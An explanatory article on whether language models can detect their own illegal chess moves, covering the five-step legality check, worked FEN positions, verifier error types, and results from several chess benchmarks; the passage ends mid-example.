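# Can a language model check whether its own chess moves are legal?

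## What checking a chess move involves

A chess move is legal if it follows every rule of the game in the current position. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can recite those rules but sometimes break them, for example by moving a bishop through a pawn or leaving their king in check. Whether a model can catch its own illegal moves is a different question from how well it plays. Checking legality takes several steps, and a model can fail at any of them.

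### How a language model produces a move

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one, often the most probable. The model generates a chess move, which is a short string, in the same way as any other text.

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained small models only on sequences of moves. Each move names the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so g1f3 moves the piece on g1 to f3, and each square name is one token. Suppose a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, and the next token is f1, where White's bishop stands. The model then predicts the destination, which can legally be e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. Predicting g1 suggests that the model has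 not correctly tracked which piece is on f1, since bishops can't move sideways, while predicting g2 suggests that it has not accounted for White's own pawn there.

The model does not check the rules at any point in this procedure. It often produces legal moves because training made them probable. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that a model that learns to predict the next move of well-played games gets no signal that separates an illegal move from a legal but terrible one, because strong players make neither. Larger general-purpose models can write out reasoning before choosing a move, but the reasoning comes from the same token-by-token process and can contain the same mistakes.

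A program called a harness shows the model the position, reads its move and handles errors. It has to distinguish unreadable replies from illegal moves, because only illegal moves involve the rules of chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a benchmark built on full games, replies with no recognisable action made up 62.1% of the errors per move and illegal moves the other 37.9%.

Some harnesses show the model the current position. Others give it only the list of past moves, so it has to work out the position by replaying the game. Walker and Lyons (2026) built a large test of this task in *Chess-World-Model*. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 of its labels are right. Of these, 64 give the contents of the squares, and the other 11 cover whose turn it is, the castling rights, any en passant capture and two move counters. The 11 are needed because the arrangement of the pieces doesn't fully describe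 the position. For example, if White's king moves from e1 to e2 and later returns, every piece may stand where it stood before, but White can no longer castle.

If a model replaying a game leaves a rook on the wrong square at move 12, the rook is still misplaced at move 30, and every legality check in between uses the faulty board. *ChessArena* (2025) asked two reasoning models to reconstruct the board during blindfold play, where the model sees no board. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 5% of cases and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking in 1%. *Zugwise* (2026), a tool for digitising handwritten scoresheets, leaves the board and all questions of legality to an ordinary program, and gives as one reason that language models still cannot reliably keep an exact board over a complete game.

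### The check, step by step

FIDE, the international chess federation, defines a legal move in its *Laws of Chess* (2022) as one that meets all the relevant requirements of Articles 3.1 to 3.9, which cover how the pieces move and when a king is in check. Checking a move against these articles takes five steps.

1. Read the position: which piece stands on each square, whose turn it is, and which castling and en passant rights exist.
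2. Confirm the piece. The starting square must hold a piece of the side to move, the destination must fit that piece's pattern of movement, and no piece of the same colour may stand there.
3. Confirm the path. Bishops, rooks and queens may not pass over other pieces, while knights may. A pawn needs empty squares to advance and an enemy piece to capture diagonally.
4. Make the move on a copy of the board and take off any captured piece.
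5. Test the king. If any enemy piece now attacks the mover's own king, the move is illegal.

Programmers call a move that passes the first three steps "pseudo-legal". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Pseudo-Legal Move* describes such a move as consistent with the board, the moving piece and the squares in between, but it may still be illegal because it leaves the mover's own king in check. A legal move passes all five steps.

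The order of the last two steps matters. Suppose a rook on e8 checks a white king on e2, and the king retreats to e1. Before the move, e1 looks safe because the king blocks the file. After the move, the rook's line runs through e2 to e1, so the king is still in check. Step 5 also has a detail that beginners get wrong. An enemy piece attacks a square even if moving there would expose its own king, so a king may not move to that square.

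Three special moves have extra conditions. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, and the rook moves to the square the king crossed. This is legal only if neither piece has moved before, no piece stands between them, and no enemy piece attacks the square the king leaves, crosses or reaches. En passant lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to stand beside it, as if that pawn had advanced only one. This capture is legal only on the next move. In promotion, a pawn that reaches the last rank must become a queen, rook, bishop or knight as part of the same move.

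A rules engine is an ordinary program that performs all these checks exactly. The documentation page python-chess' *Core* describes a widely used one that can list every legal move in a position or test whether a single move is legal.

### A knight that cannot move

FEN, a one-line text notation for chess positions, makes it possible to write down a small example:

`k3r3/8/8/8/8/8/4N3/4K3 w - - 0 1`

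The first block lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, separated by slashes. Lower-case letters are black pieces, capitals are white ones, and digits count empty squares. So Black has a king on a8 and a rook on e8, and White has a knight on e2 and a king on e1. The "w" means it is White's move, the two dashes mean that castling and en passant are unavailable, and the final numbers are move counters.

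The knight's move from e2 to f4 is pseudo-legal. It is White's turn, the knight is White's, f4 is empty, and moving one file across and two ranks up fits a knight. But once the knight leaves e2, every square from e7 to e2 is empty, so the rook on e8 attacks the white king on e1 and the move is illegal.

The knight's five other pseudo-legal moves, to c1, c3, d4, g1 and g3, are all illegal for the same reason. A knight always changes file when it moves, so this one cannot leave e2 and still block the e-file. Chess players call such a piece pinned.

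That leaves the king, which has five neighbouring squares. Its own knight occupies e2. No black piece attacks the other four, d1, d2, f1 and f2, because the rook covers only the eighth rank and the e-file down to the knight, and the black king is far away in the corner. White therefore has ten pseudo-legal moves, of which four are legal.

Although the position has few pieces, it can expose two mistakes. A checker that knows how knights move but stops after step 3 will wrongly accept all six knight moves. A checker that tests the king before making the move will also accept them, because White is not in check until the knight moves. The notation makes the problem harder for a program that reads text. The rook, the knight and the king share a file, but they appear in separate groups of characters in the string, so the program has to count squares to find that they line up.

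### One witness against a full search

The rook on e8 is enough to show that the knight can't legally move to f4. A specific fact that proves a move illegal, like this one, is called a witness. Anyone can check it by looking only at the e-file.

No single fact proves that a move is legal. To prove that the king may go to d2, a checker has to rule out every possible attacker of that square. An attack could come along any of eight lines (ranks, files and diagonals) or from any of the six squares a knight's move away, so there are fourteen places to check. The checker could instead go through the enemy pieces one by one, which is quick with two black pieces but takes longer at the start of a game, when there are sixteen.

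A rules engine can easily show that a move is legal or that it is illegal, so the difference between the two tasks hardly matters. It matters more for a model that works in writing. The model can correctly show that a move is illegal in one line, but to show that a move is legal it has to list every check the move passes, and a list with one check missing reads just as well as a complete one.

Small, exact tools can find a piece that attacks the king or confirm that there is none. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), a study of chess commentary by language models, gave a judging model a set of such tools, including one that lists the pieces attacking a square and one that tests whether a piece is pinned. If the first tool is run on the king's square after a move and returns an enemy rook on e8, the move is illegal. If it returns an empty list, the king is not in check.

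But a piece cited as a witness proves something only if it is on the board. A model could reject the king's move to d2 because of a black queen on a5. A queen there would attack d2 across an open diagonal, but the example position has no such queen. In *ChessQA*, Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) examined the mistakes of GPT-5, the best model in their test, and found that it occasionally misplaced a knight or invented pieces. Such errors are easy to catch by comparing the named piece and square with the position.

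### Four abilities

It helps to separate four things that a phrase like "knows the rules" runs together.

Checking one's own chess move involves four abilities. The first is stating a rule, for example that no player may leave their own king in check. The second is tracking the position from a list of moves or a notation such as FEN. The third is applying the rule to that position, which is the five-step procedure. The fourth is noticing one's own violation by checking a move one has just chosen, without anyone pointing to the problem, and accepting the result.

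ChessQA offers some evidence that reading the board and applying the rules are separate abilities. Wen and colleagues set separate tasks for listing the pieces on the board, listing the legal moves, and updating a position after up to 15 moves. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 97% on this group of basic tasks. On harder questions, its errors included both misread boards and faulty reasoning about legality. The researchers then gave two weaker models a plain list of the pieces in the prompt, which removed most of the work of reading the position. Overall accuracy rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a fair part of their difficulty was in reading the board. It is hard to tell from these totals how much of the remaining difficulty concerns legality, because the benchmark also covers tactics and which side stands better.

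The fourth ability is the easiest to overlook. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) asked models to estimate who was winning in positions that included some illegal ones. One had a white pawn on g1, which is impossible because white pawns start on the second rank and only move forward. The requested answer format had a field for errors, but DeepSeek Chat left it empty and gave White a certain win. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also returned numbers. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and identified the pawn. The other four probably could have explained how pawns move, but they gave the evaluation the prompt asked for. This is only one position, and it doesn't test the fourth ability directly because the violation was in the input rather than in a model's own move. The direct test is to ask a model to judge its own answer.

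Conventional software has the same gap. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, also returned a number for the position with the pawn on g1. In python-chess, the function that makes a move does not check whether the move is legal, and the documentation leaves that check to the caller. Human players can also miss illegal moves, and FIDE's laws cover those discovered later in the game. The opponent gets two extra minutes after a player's first illegal move, and the player normally loses the game after the second.

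### Verifiers and their two kinds of error

A verifier is a program, person or model that decides whether a proposed move or answer is valid. It can go wrong by rejecting a valid move, called a false alarm, or by accepting an invalid one, called a missed violation. A sound verifier has no missed violations.

Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, as the ten pseudo-legal moves of the example position show. A verifier that rejects every move is perfectly sound. It catches all six illegal knight moves, but it also raises four false alarms and leaves White with no move to play. A verifier that accepts every move raises no false alarms but misses all six violations. The first is right on six of the ten moves and the second on four, although neither uses the position. In an ordinary game, where a fairly good model plays mostly legal moves, the verifier that accepts everything would be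 right far more often. A single accuracy figure therefore reveals little about a verifier, and the rates of false alarms and missed violations have to be reported separately.

Balogh and Jelasity apply the idea of soundness to the model that produces the moves. A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one available. As with the witness, one counterexample refutes soundness, but no number of successes on a test set can establish it. Their models with the most training data played between 99.75% and 99.98% legal moves on test games, or one illegal move in every 400 to 5,000. When they searched for sequences that would provoke an illegal move, they found them for every model they had trained.

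Chess is a good place to study checking because a rules engine can always determine whether a move is legal. Researchers can therefore count a model's false alarms and missed violations exactly, over as many positions as they like. If a model reviews an essay or a business plan instead, someone has to judge the review, and that person may also be wrong. Researchers can also test a model on unfamiliar positions. Walker and Lyons included 10,000 games of uniformly random legal moves, whose positions look nothing like human play, to test whether a network has learned the rules or only the usual patterns.

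However, the verdict is exact only relative to a stated rule. ChessQA counts a pinned piece as controlling no squares, while under FIDE's laws a pinned piece still attacks them. The benchmark's prompts state this convention, so a model can follow it, but anyone comparing results across tests has to know which convention each test uses. The verdict is also exact only for moves in a given position. It is harder to check whether the position itself could have arisen in a legal game. python-chess offers only basic checks for this, and a position can pass them all and still be unreachable.

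## Whole games with and without a list of legal moves

A model can avoid every illegal move by copying from a list of legal moves if the harness provides one, but otherwise it has to carry out the five-step check itself on every turn. Three benchmarks, Kaggle Game Arena, LLM CHESS and ChessArena, show how much the list matters over whole games. In each, a rules engine catches the illegal moves, so the results measure how many illegal moves a model submits despite any checking it does before it answers, and how often it recovers after the harness rejects a move. They are only indirect evidence of whether a model can detect its own violations.

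### Kaggle Game Arena

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the chess setup on Kaggle Game Arena, where language models play chess and other games against one another. On each turn the model receives the position in FEN and all the moves played so far, but no list of legal moves. The prompt includes instructions to play its strongest move and to reason step by step before the final answer, along with a warning that the move must be legal.

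The harness accepts moves with small notation errors, such as a missing check sign. If a move is illegal or unreadable, the harness adds one line with a notice that the move was not legal and a request for another. The line includes no reason or suggested alternatives. The model has three retries for each move and loses the game if it fails a fourth time in a row.

The designers included the list of past moves alongside the FEN because some models, particularly older ones, read FEN unreliably but handled a list of moves well. *ChessArena* found a similar effect in GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI. Without a list of legal moves, 68.4% of the model's moves were legal when it was given only the FEN, and 75.4% when it was also given the game's past moves in the usual notation.

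Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a sample prompt from late in a game, with Black to move in this position:

`8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54`

Black has a king on f3, a rook on f5 and a pawn on b5. White has only a king, on h3. Black's pieces have eighteen pseudo-legal moves: eight for the king, nine for the rook and one for the pawn. Three of the king's moves, to g2, g3 and g4, are illegal because the white king attacks those squares. So even with four pieces on the board, one pseudo-legal move in six breaks the rules, and a model that never tests its king's safety could easily choose one. (The best move is the rook's to h5, which is checkmate.)

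The published results cover eleven models from five companies, chosen in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each model as White, so every model played 400. The platform converts the results into Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. It sets the weakest model's rating to zero, so the ratings can't be compared directly with human ones. The table lists the seven models for which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe the number of retries.

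| Model | Rating | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | below 0.2 |
| o3 | 1009 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | about 0.5 to 1.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | more than 5, often more than 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | more than 5, often more than 10 |

Of the other four, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reached 1297, GPT-5 mini 525, Claude Opus 4.5 236 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 189.

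Stronger models mostly needed fewer retries, though o3 seems to have needed more than GPT-5.2 despite its higher rating. The counts include unreadable answers, so they give an upper limit on the number of illegal moves. The counts still vary widely. In a 40-move game, ten retries mean that about one answer in five was unusable, while 0.2 retries mean about one in 200.

Most retries came later in the game. When a weak model needed many, only about 10 to 20% came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because models have memorised standard openings. The researchers often saw a model in check propose a move that left its king in check, which fails step 5 of the legality check. The number of retries also depended on the opponent's strength. A strong opponent may give check more often, leaving fewer legal replies, though the published analysis does not test this.

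Nearly all the models chose the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings. The ratings and the pattern of retries barely changed. The results therefore probably don't depend on one familiar opening, though all 20 are among the most common in human play.

### Legal moves on request

*LLM CHESS* set an easier task. It tested more than 50 models, most of them against an opponent that chose its moves at random. A model could request the board, request the list of legal moves, or make a move. It did not see the earlier moves. A model lost if it went ten exchanges without making a move, or if it failed three times within one exchange to give a valid action. It could also lose by checkmate, though a random player seldom checkmates.

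Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45.4% of their games on average and lost 24.4% because they failed to follow the instructions. The benchmark counts unreadable replies and illegal moves together as such failures. The other models won 0.7% of their games and lost 71.9% because of these failures. The random player checkmated them in only 2.8% of games, so nearly all of their defeats came from their own invalid replies.

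Some models could follow the rules without playing well. GPT-4o lost no games through invalid replies, but it drew 90% of its games against the random player and won 3.3%. DeepSeek-R1 won 23.3% of its games but lost 60% through invalid replies. A tournament result that combined invalid replies with weak play would make it hard to tell which problem a model had.

The researchers then changed what the harness provided. They ran 30 games in each setting with two small reasoning models at low reasoning effort. The scores below are percentages of the maximum, counting a win as one point and a draw as half a point.

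| What the model gets | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board and legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Board and legal moves always in the prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board on request, no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

Grok 3 Mini clearly needed the list. o4-mini scored higher without a list than when it could ask for one, and higher still when the list was already in the prompt. Its main difficulty seems to have been choosing among the actions rather than working out which moves were legal. With only 30 games per setting, chance could explain o4-mini's rise from 73.3 to 86.7, but it is less likely to explain Grok 3 Mini's fall from 61.7 to 36.7.

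### The same models with and without the list

ChessArena gives the most direct comparison, because it ran several of the same models with and without a list of legal moves. Its players were language models from 2025, a random player, and Maia-1100, a chess program built to play like a human amateur. In most games, the prompt contained the FEN and the last ten moves, and could also include the list of legal moves. In blindfold games, the model received the past moves as a conversation instead of the FEN. A model could retry five times before it forfeited the game.

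The next table gives illegal moves as a percentage of all attempts, including retries. It leaves out unreadable answers. The model saw the position in all the games except those in the row marked blindfold.

| Model | Illegal, with list | Illegal, without list | Rating, with list | Rating, without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 0.3% | 8.7% | 1830 | 1743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 9.2% | 1819 | 1616 |
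| GPT-4.1 | 1.6% | 18.4% | 1686 | 1623 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (blindfold) | 1.3% | 24.7% | 1625 | 1588 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 0.2% | 30.7% | 1776 | 1472 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 1553 | 1482 |

Without the list, all six models made far more illegal moves and their ratings fell. The ratings are uncertain by roughly 100 to 180 points in either direction, so most of the individual drops could be due to chance, but a drop in all six is more telling. These ratings use a different scale from Game Arena's, so the two can't be compared.

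Even with the list in the prompt, some models chose moves that were not on it. Doubao-1.5-Pro made illegal moves in 5.9% of its attempts, DeepSeek-V3 in 9.4% of its attempts in blindfold games, and the small coding model Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct in 43.5%. *ChessArena* treats such errors as failures to follow instructions. A model could avoid them without any chess knowledge by comparing its answer with the prompt.

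In the tournament, 31.1% of games ended because a model could not produce a valid move, while 25.2% ended in checkmate. The random player won 91 games, 87 of them by forfeit. It finished above several language models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B, even though that model had the list of legal moves. A rating from such a tournament therefore reflects both how well a model plays and how reliably it gives valid answers.

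The researchers also tested 1,000 single positions, with no retries. o3 gave a legal move in 99.6% of them with the list and 98.0% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.4% to 85.5%, GPT-4.1 from 97.5% to 71.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 99.6% to 68.4%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 96.2% to 9.8%, which suggests that it had mostly been copying moves from the list.

Training raised that last figure considerably. ChessArena first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chess text and good moves from stronger models, then trained it further with rewards for a readable answer, a legal move and one of the top moves according to the engine Stockfish. Without the list, its share of legal moves rose to 66.3% after the first stage and 87.6% after the second. The resulting model is listed as Qwen3-8B-Chess in the table above. A model can thus learn to produce far more legal moves, but these results do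 not show whether it also learned to recognise its remaining errors.

In another test, models had to list the legal moves of a single piece. Of the moves GPT-4.1 listed, 89.3% were legal, and it found 92.1% of the legal moves. For o3, both figures were 98.5%. ChessArena observes that only models above 90% on both measures could play effectively without a list of legal moves. A player choosing a move has to consider all of its pieces, and an error about any of them can lead to an illegal move.

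Illegal moves came mainly late in the game in Game Arena, but in ChessArena they were more common early on. Across all models in ChessArena, 5.4% of attempts were illegal in the first 40 moves, compared with 1.4% between moves 120 and 160. Illegal moves were also more common when there were more pieces on the board and more legal moves to choose from.

The difference may come from which games the figures include. Most ChessArena models had the list of legal moves, which usually gets shorter as pieces leave the board. Models that often broke the rules also tended to forfeit early. DeepSeek-V3 without the list lost at about move 11 on average, so its games contributed little to the figures for later stages. Game Arena's analysis compares the two halves of games within each pairing, so it better shows how one model's reliability changes during a game.

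In blindfold games, reasoning models had more trouble as the conversation grew longer. Without the list, DeepSeek-R1's legal moves came after an average of 72 turns of conversation, and its illegal moves after 112. For GPT-4.1, both averages were 94. The researchers read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 was trying to rebuild the board, which becomes harder with every move, while GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move in the conversation. A model that guesses this way does not get worse as the game gets longer, because it is not tracking the position.

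### When the list makes the moves worse

A list of legal moves prevents most illegal moves, but ChessArena found that models without a separate reasoning stage often skipped their analysis when the prompt included the list. In one example, Qwen3-235B-A22B received the list and immediately pushed a pawn from e4 to e5. Given the same position without the list, it described the position, compared five candidate moves and developed its bishop to c4. ChessArena judged the bishop move better, though the usual move is to recapture a pawn on d4.

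The benchmark's 1,008 puzzles offer a broader test than one example. Each has a fixed solution of one or more moves, and a model must find all of them. Some models scored higher without the list of legal moves, even though an illegal move counts as a failure. GPT-4.1 rose from 7.2% with the list to 15.9% without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 14.0% to 19.9%, and o3 slightly, from 55.6% to 58.6%. Other models did worse without the list, including Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking, which fell from 11.2% to 9.6%.

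The test on single positions shows the same split. Without the list, GPT-4.1 gave a legal move much less often, but it chose one of Stockfish's top moves more often, in 29.3% of positions instead of 25.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a top move less often without the list, in 18.2% of positions instead of 26.1%. So the list may discourage some models from analysing the position, but this isn't a general rule. The published tests don't measure how much each model wrote with and without the list, so they can't confirm that shorter deliberation causes the weaker moves.

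Without the list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 solved more than twice as many puzzles, but its rating in whole games did not improve and may have fallen. This is partly because puzzles are short and a failure affects only that puzzle. In a game, the model has to produce a legal move dozens of times in a row, and it loses the whole game if it cannot do so in even one position.

### How small error rates add up

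If a model plays an illegal move with probability *p* on each turn, independently of other turns, the probability that it plays *n* moves without an illegal one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the probability of no illegal moves in a 40-move game is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%. If *p* is 5%, it is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

This explains why a rate of legal moves that looks good on single positions can be poor over a whole game. o3 scored 98.0% in ChessArena's single-position test, and at that rate it would complete about 45% of 40-move games without an illegal move. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% and would complete about 0.2% of them. The specialised models of Balogh and Jelasity, which made one illegal move in every 400 to 5,000 moves, would complete between 90% and 99%.

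The formula is only a rough guide. The single-position test counts any answer that isn't a legal move as an error, and its positions come from all stages of play, whereas a real game begins with familiar opening moves. If a model makes most of its errors in a few difficult games, it will play more games without an illegal move than the formula predicts. Still, to play nine out of ten 40-move games without an illegal move, a model has to keep its error rate to about one move in 400.

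Even with retries, models forfeit games much more often than we would expect if each attempt failed independently of the others. With a 5% chance of failure per attempt, independent attempts would fail four times in a row with probability 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Under Game Arena's rules, such a model would forfeit about one 40-move game in 4,000.

### Why retries help less than expected

In ChessArena's published totals, GPT-4.1 played 106 games without the list and made roughly 1,800 moves. Of its attempts, 28.2% failed, with 18.4% illegal and 9.8% unreadable. If every attempt had the same independent chance of failing, the six failures in a row that forfeit a game would happen about once in 2,000 moves. GPT-4.1 would then have forfeited about one game, but it forfeited 34.

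The next table repeats this calculation for the models that forfeited games without the list. The expected number is a range because "five retries" may mean five or six attempts in all.

| Model | Unreadable | Illegal | Forfeits expected | Forfeits observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 18.4% | 1 to 3 | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (blindfold) | 1.4% | 24.7% | 1 or fewer | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.4% | 40.8% | 2 to 6 | 14 |
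| Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking | 16.9% | 8.7% | about 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 0.0% | 30.7% | 1 or fewer | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.5% | 9.2% | 6 to 13 | 11 |
| o3 | 51.1% | 1.6% | 11 to 22 | 6 |

The expected numbers are approximate because they use rounded average game lengths. They also use failure rates that count repeated failures in forfeited games, so the true rate on a first attempt is probably lower, which would make the expected numbers even smaller.

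Four of the first five models in the table failed mainly through illegal moves, and all five forfeited far more games than they would have if their attempts were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 failed mainly through unreadable answers. Gemini forfeited about as often as expected under independence, and o3 less often. This fits ChessArena's observation that reasoning models often got the format wrong at first and corrected it on a later attempt. A model only has to rewrite a legal move that it gave in the wrong format, but to replace an illegal move it has to find out what it got wrong about the board.

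o3, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-Seed-1-6-Thinking are exceptions, with no recorded forfeits in blindfold games without the list. This is unsurprising for o3, because fewer than one in ten of its attempts failed, but odd for Doubao, since 39.2% of its attempts were illegal and the calculation predicts between two and five forfeits.

The main reason for the gap is that positions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model fails on 10% of first attempts, and the harness allows four attempts per move, as in Game Arena. If every position were equally difficult, the probability of four failures in a row would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the model would forfeit about 0.4% of its 40-move games.

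Now suppose that nine positions in ten are easy, with a failure rate of 5%, and one in ten is hard, with a failure rate of 55%. The average is still 10%. But in a hard position, the model fails four times in a row with probability 0.55⁴, or about 9%. Since one position in ten is hard, this happens on about 0.9% of all moves. The model therefore forfeits about 31% of its games, roughly 80 times as many as in the first case.

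When the failure rate *p* varies from one position to another, the average of *p*⁴ is always larger than the fourth power of the average *p*. A tournament organiser therefore can't work out how many retries a model needs from its average error rate, and would have to know how often the model fails again after it has failed once.

Most of Qwen3-8B-Chess's illegal attempts came from a few positions. Without the list, it made roughly 70 illegal attempts in 16 games. Nine of those games ended in forfeits, and each forfeit required five or six illegal attempts in a row, so about 45 to 54 of the roughly 70 came from nine positions. It was fairly reliable elsewhere, which is consistent with its 87.6% on single positions.

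Attempts within a single position are also likely to resemble one another. If a model has overlooked a rook that pins its knight, it may try moving the knight to a different square and fail for the same reason. ChessArena also ran its models at a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable output. This reduces variety between attempts, although the prompt does change when the harness reports an error.

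Retries sometimes work. ChessArena collected 652 cases in which a model first failed to give a legal move and later found a good one, and used them to train its own models. After each failure, the harness had told the model that something was wrong. In Game Arena, that message is always correct, but it leaves out the evidence, such as the rook that would give check. Its designers omitted such details on purpose so that a model has to find its mistake by reasoning about the position again.

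## Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

A model that plays legal moves in well-known positions may be applying the rules or repeating moves that were common in its training data. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the position or the rules so that familiar moves are no longer legal. The change should have little effect on a model that applies the rules, but it should cause more mistakes in one that relies on familiar play.

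### Swapping the knights and bishops

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. Each model read a four-move opening and judged whether it was legal. The pieces began on their usual squares in one version of the task, while the other version swapped the knights and bishops. This arrangement also occurs in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions.

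The swap changes which opening moves are legal without changing how any piece moves. White's knights now start on c1 and f1, and the bishops on b1 and g1. Moving a knight to f3, a common first move in ordinary chess, is now illegal because neither knight can reach that square in one move. Moving a knight to g3, which is impossible on the first move of an ordinary game, is now legal. A model that judges by familiarity will accept the move to f3 (a missed violation) and reject the move to g3 (a false alarm).

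A low score on the altered version could also mean that the model ignored the instruction about the swap. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check, which asked where the knights and bishops started. They built 11 such pairs of tasks in all, including some in programming, music and drawing. GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks but still did consistently worse on the altered tasks. Prompting the models to think step by step did not close the gap.

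The models mostly scored above chance on the altered tasks, and those that did well on the ordinary versions tended to do better on the altered ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that models combine reasoning with memorised procedures.

This test is closer to self-checking than a tournament is, because the models judge moves instead of choosing them. But they did not choose the openings they judged, and all four are older than the models trained to reason at length.

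### Altered rules outside chess

Swapping the pieces changes the position but not the rules. Wu and colleagues also changed a rule, in the card game SET. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols. Three cards form a set if, for each of these attributes, they are all the same or all different. In the altered game, exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number of symbols. If two cards show one symbol each, the third must also show one under the normal rule, but two or three under the altered rule.

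The model saw two cards and had to find a third on the table that completed the set. In the comprehension check, it judged whether given sets were valid under each rule. The two tasks separate understanding the new rule from using it in a search, where the model may fall back on the old rule.

The clearest example is arithmetic, where the models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in four other bases. In base 9, 45 plus 36 is 82, so a model that answers 81 has added in base 10. For the comprehension check, the models had to give the number after a given one, which requires knowing when to carry. In some cases, accuracy fell from nearly perfect in base 10 to nearly zero in another base.

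All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. Familiarity therefore seems to matter more than similarity to the usual rule. GPT-4 improved when the prompt included up to 16 worked examples, but a substantial gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

These tasks may not be equally difficult, however. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. The chess test avoids most of this problem because the swapped position has the same pieces and rules of movement as the normal one.

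### From well-known openings to random boards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested newer models on positions that were more or less similar to common play. They built three sets of 500 positions:

- Familiar positions, which occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
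- Random-move positions, which arise when each side plays ten random legal moves from the start. The researchers discarded any that appeared in the database.
- Random boards, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. The researchers kept only those that passed python-chess's validity checks, had at least one legal move and did not appear in the database.

Each model received the FEN and had to recommend the best move and justify it in at most three sentences, with no list of legal moves and no retries. It gave the move both in standard notation, such as Nf3, and in coordinates, such as g1f3. Any answer without a legal move counted as illegal, so the figures below include a few unreadable answers. The GPT figures use the coordinate answers, and the other two rows use standard notation.

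| Model | Familiar positions | Random-move positions | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Gemini and Claude ran at their lowest reasoning settings. Every model made the most illegal moves on random boards. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had an illegal-move rate almost four fifths lower than GPT-4o's on familiar positions, but nearly the same rate on random boards.

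Claude's last figure is probably too high. Its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and on 200 of the 500 random boards it reached the limit because it wrote out its reasoning before giving the required short answer. Its rate on the other 300 boards was 54.3%, but those boards may have been easier, so this isn't a reliable estimate of its performance without the limit.

More reasoning helped GPT-5 a great deal. With moderate effort, it made no illegal moves in familiar and random-move positions and 62 on random boards. It also used more tokens as the positions became less familiar, averaging about 3,400 for familiar positions, 11,800 for random-move positions and 17,000 for random boards.

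Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models do not reliably apply the rules in unfamiliar positions. They regard the illegal moves as stronger evidence of this than the quality of the moves. Anyone may find it harder to choose a good move in an unfamiliar position, but the rules are the same in every position, and checking a move takes a limited number of steps.

They did not test human players on the same boards for comparison. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which experts and novices had to detect checks on diagrams that used unfamiliar letters for the pieces. The players took longer than with the usual symbols, but both groups made errors less than 1% of the time. That task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a board with about twenty pieces.

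### Random boards also contain more checks

The rules are the same on every board, but it isn't equally easy to break them. Consider a white king on e1, a white knight on g2, a black king on a8 and a black rook on e8:

`k3r3/8/8/8/8/8/6N1/4K3 w - - 0 1`

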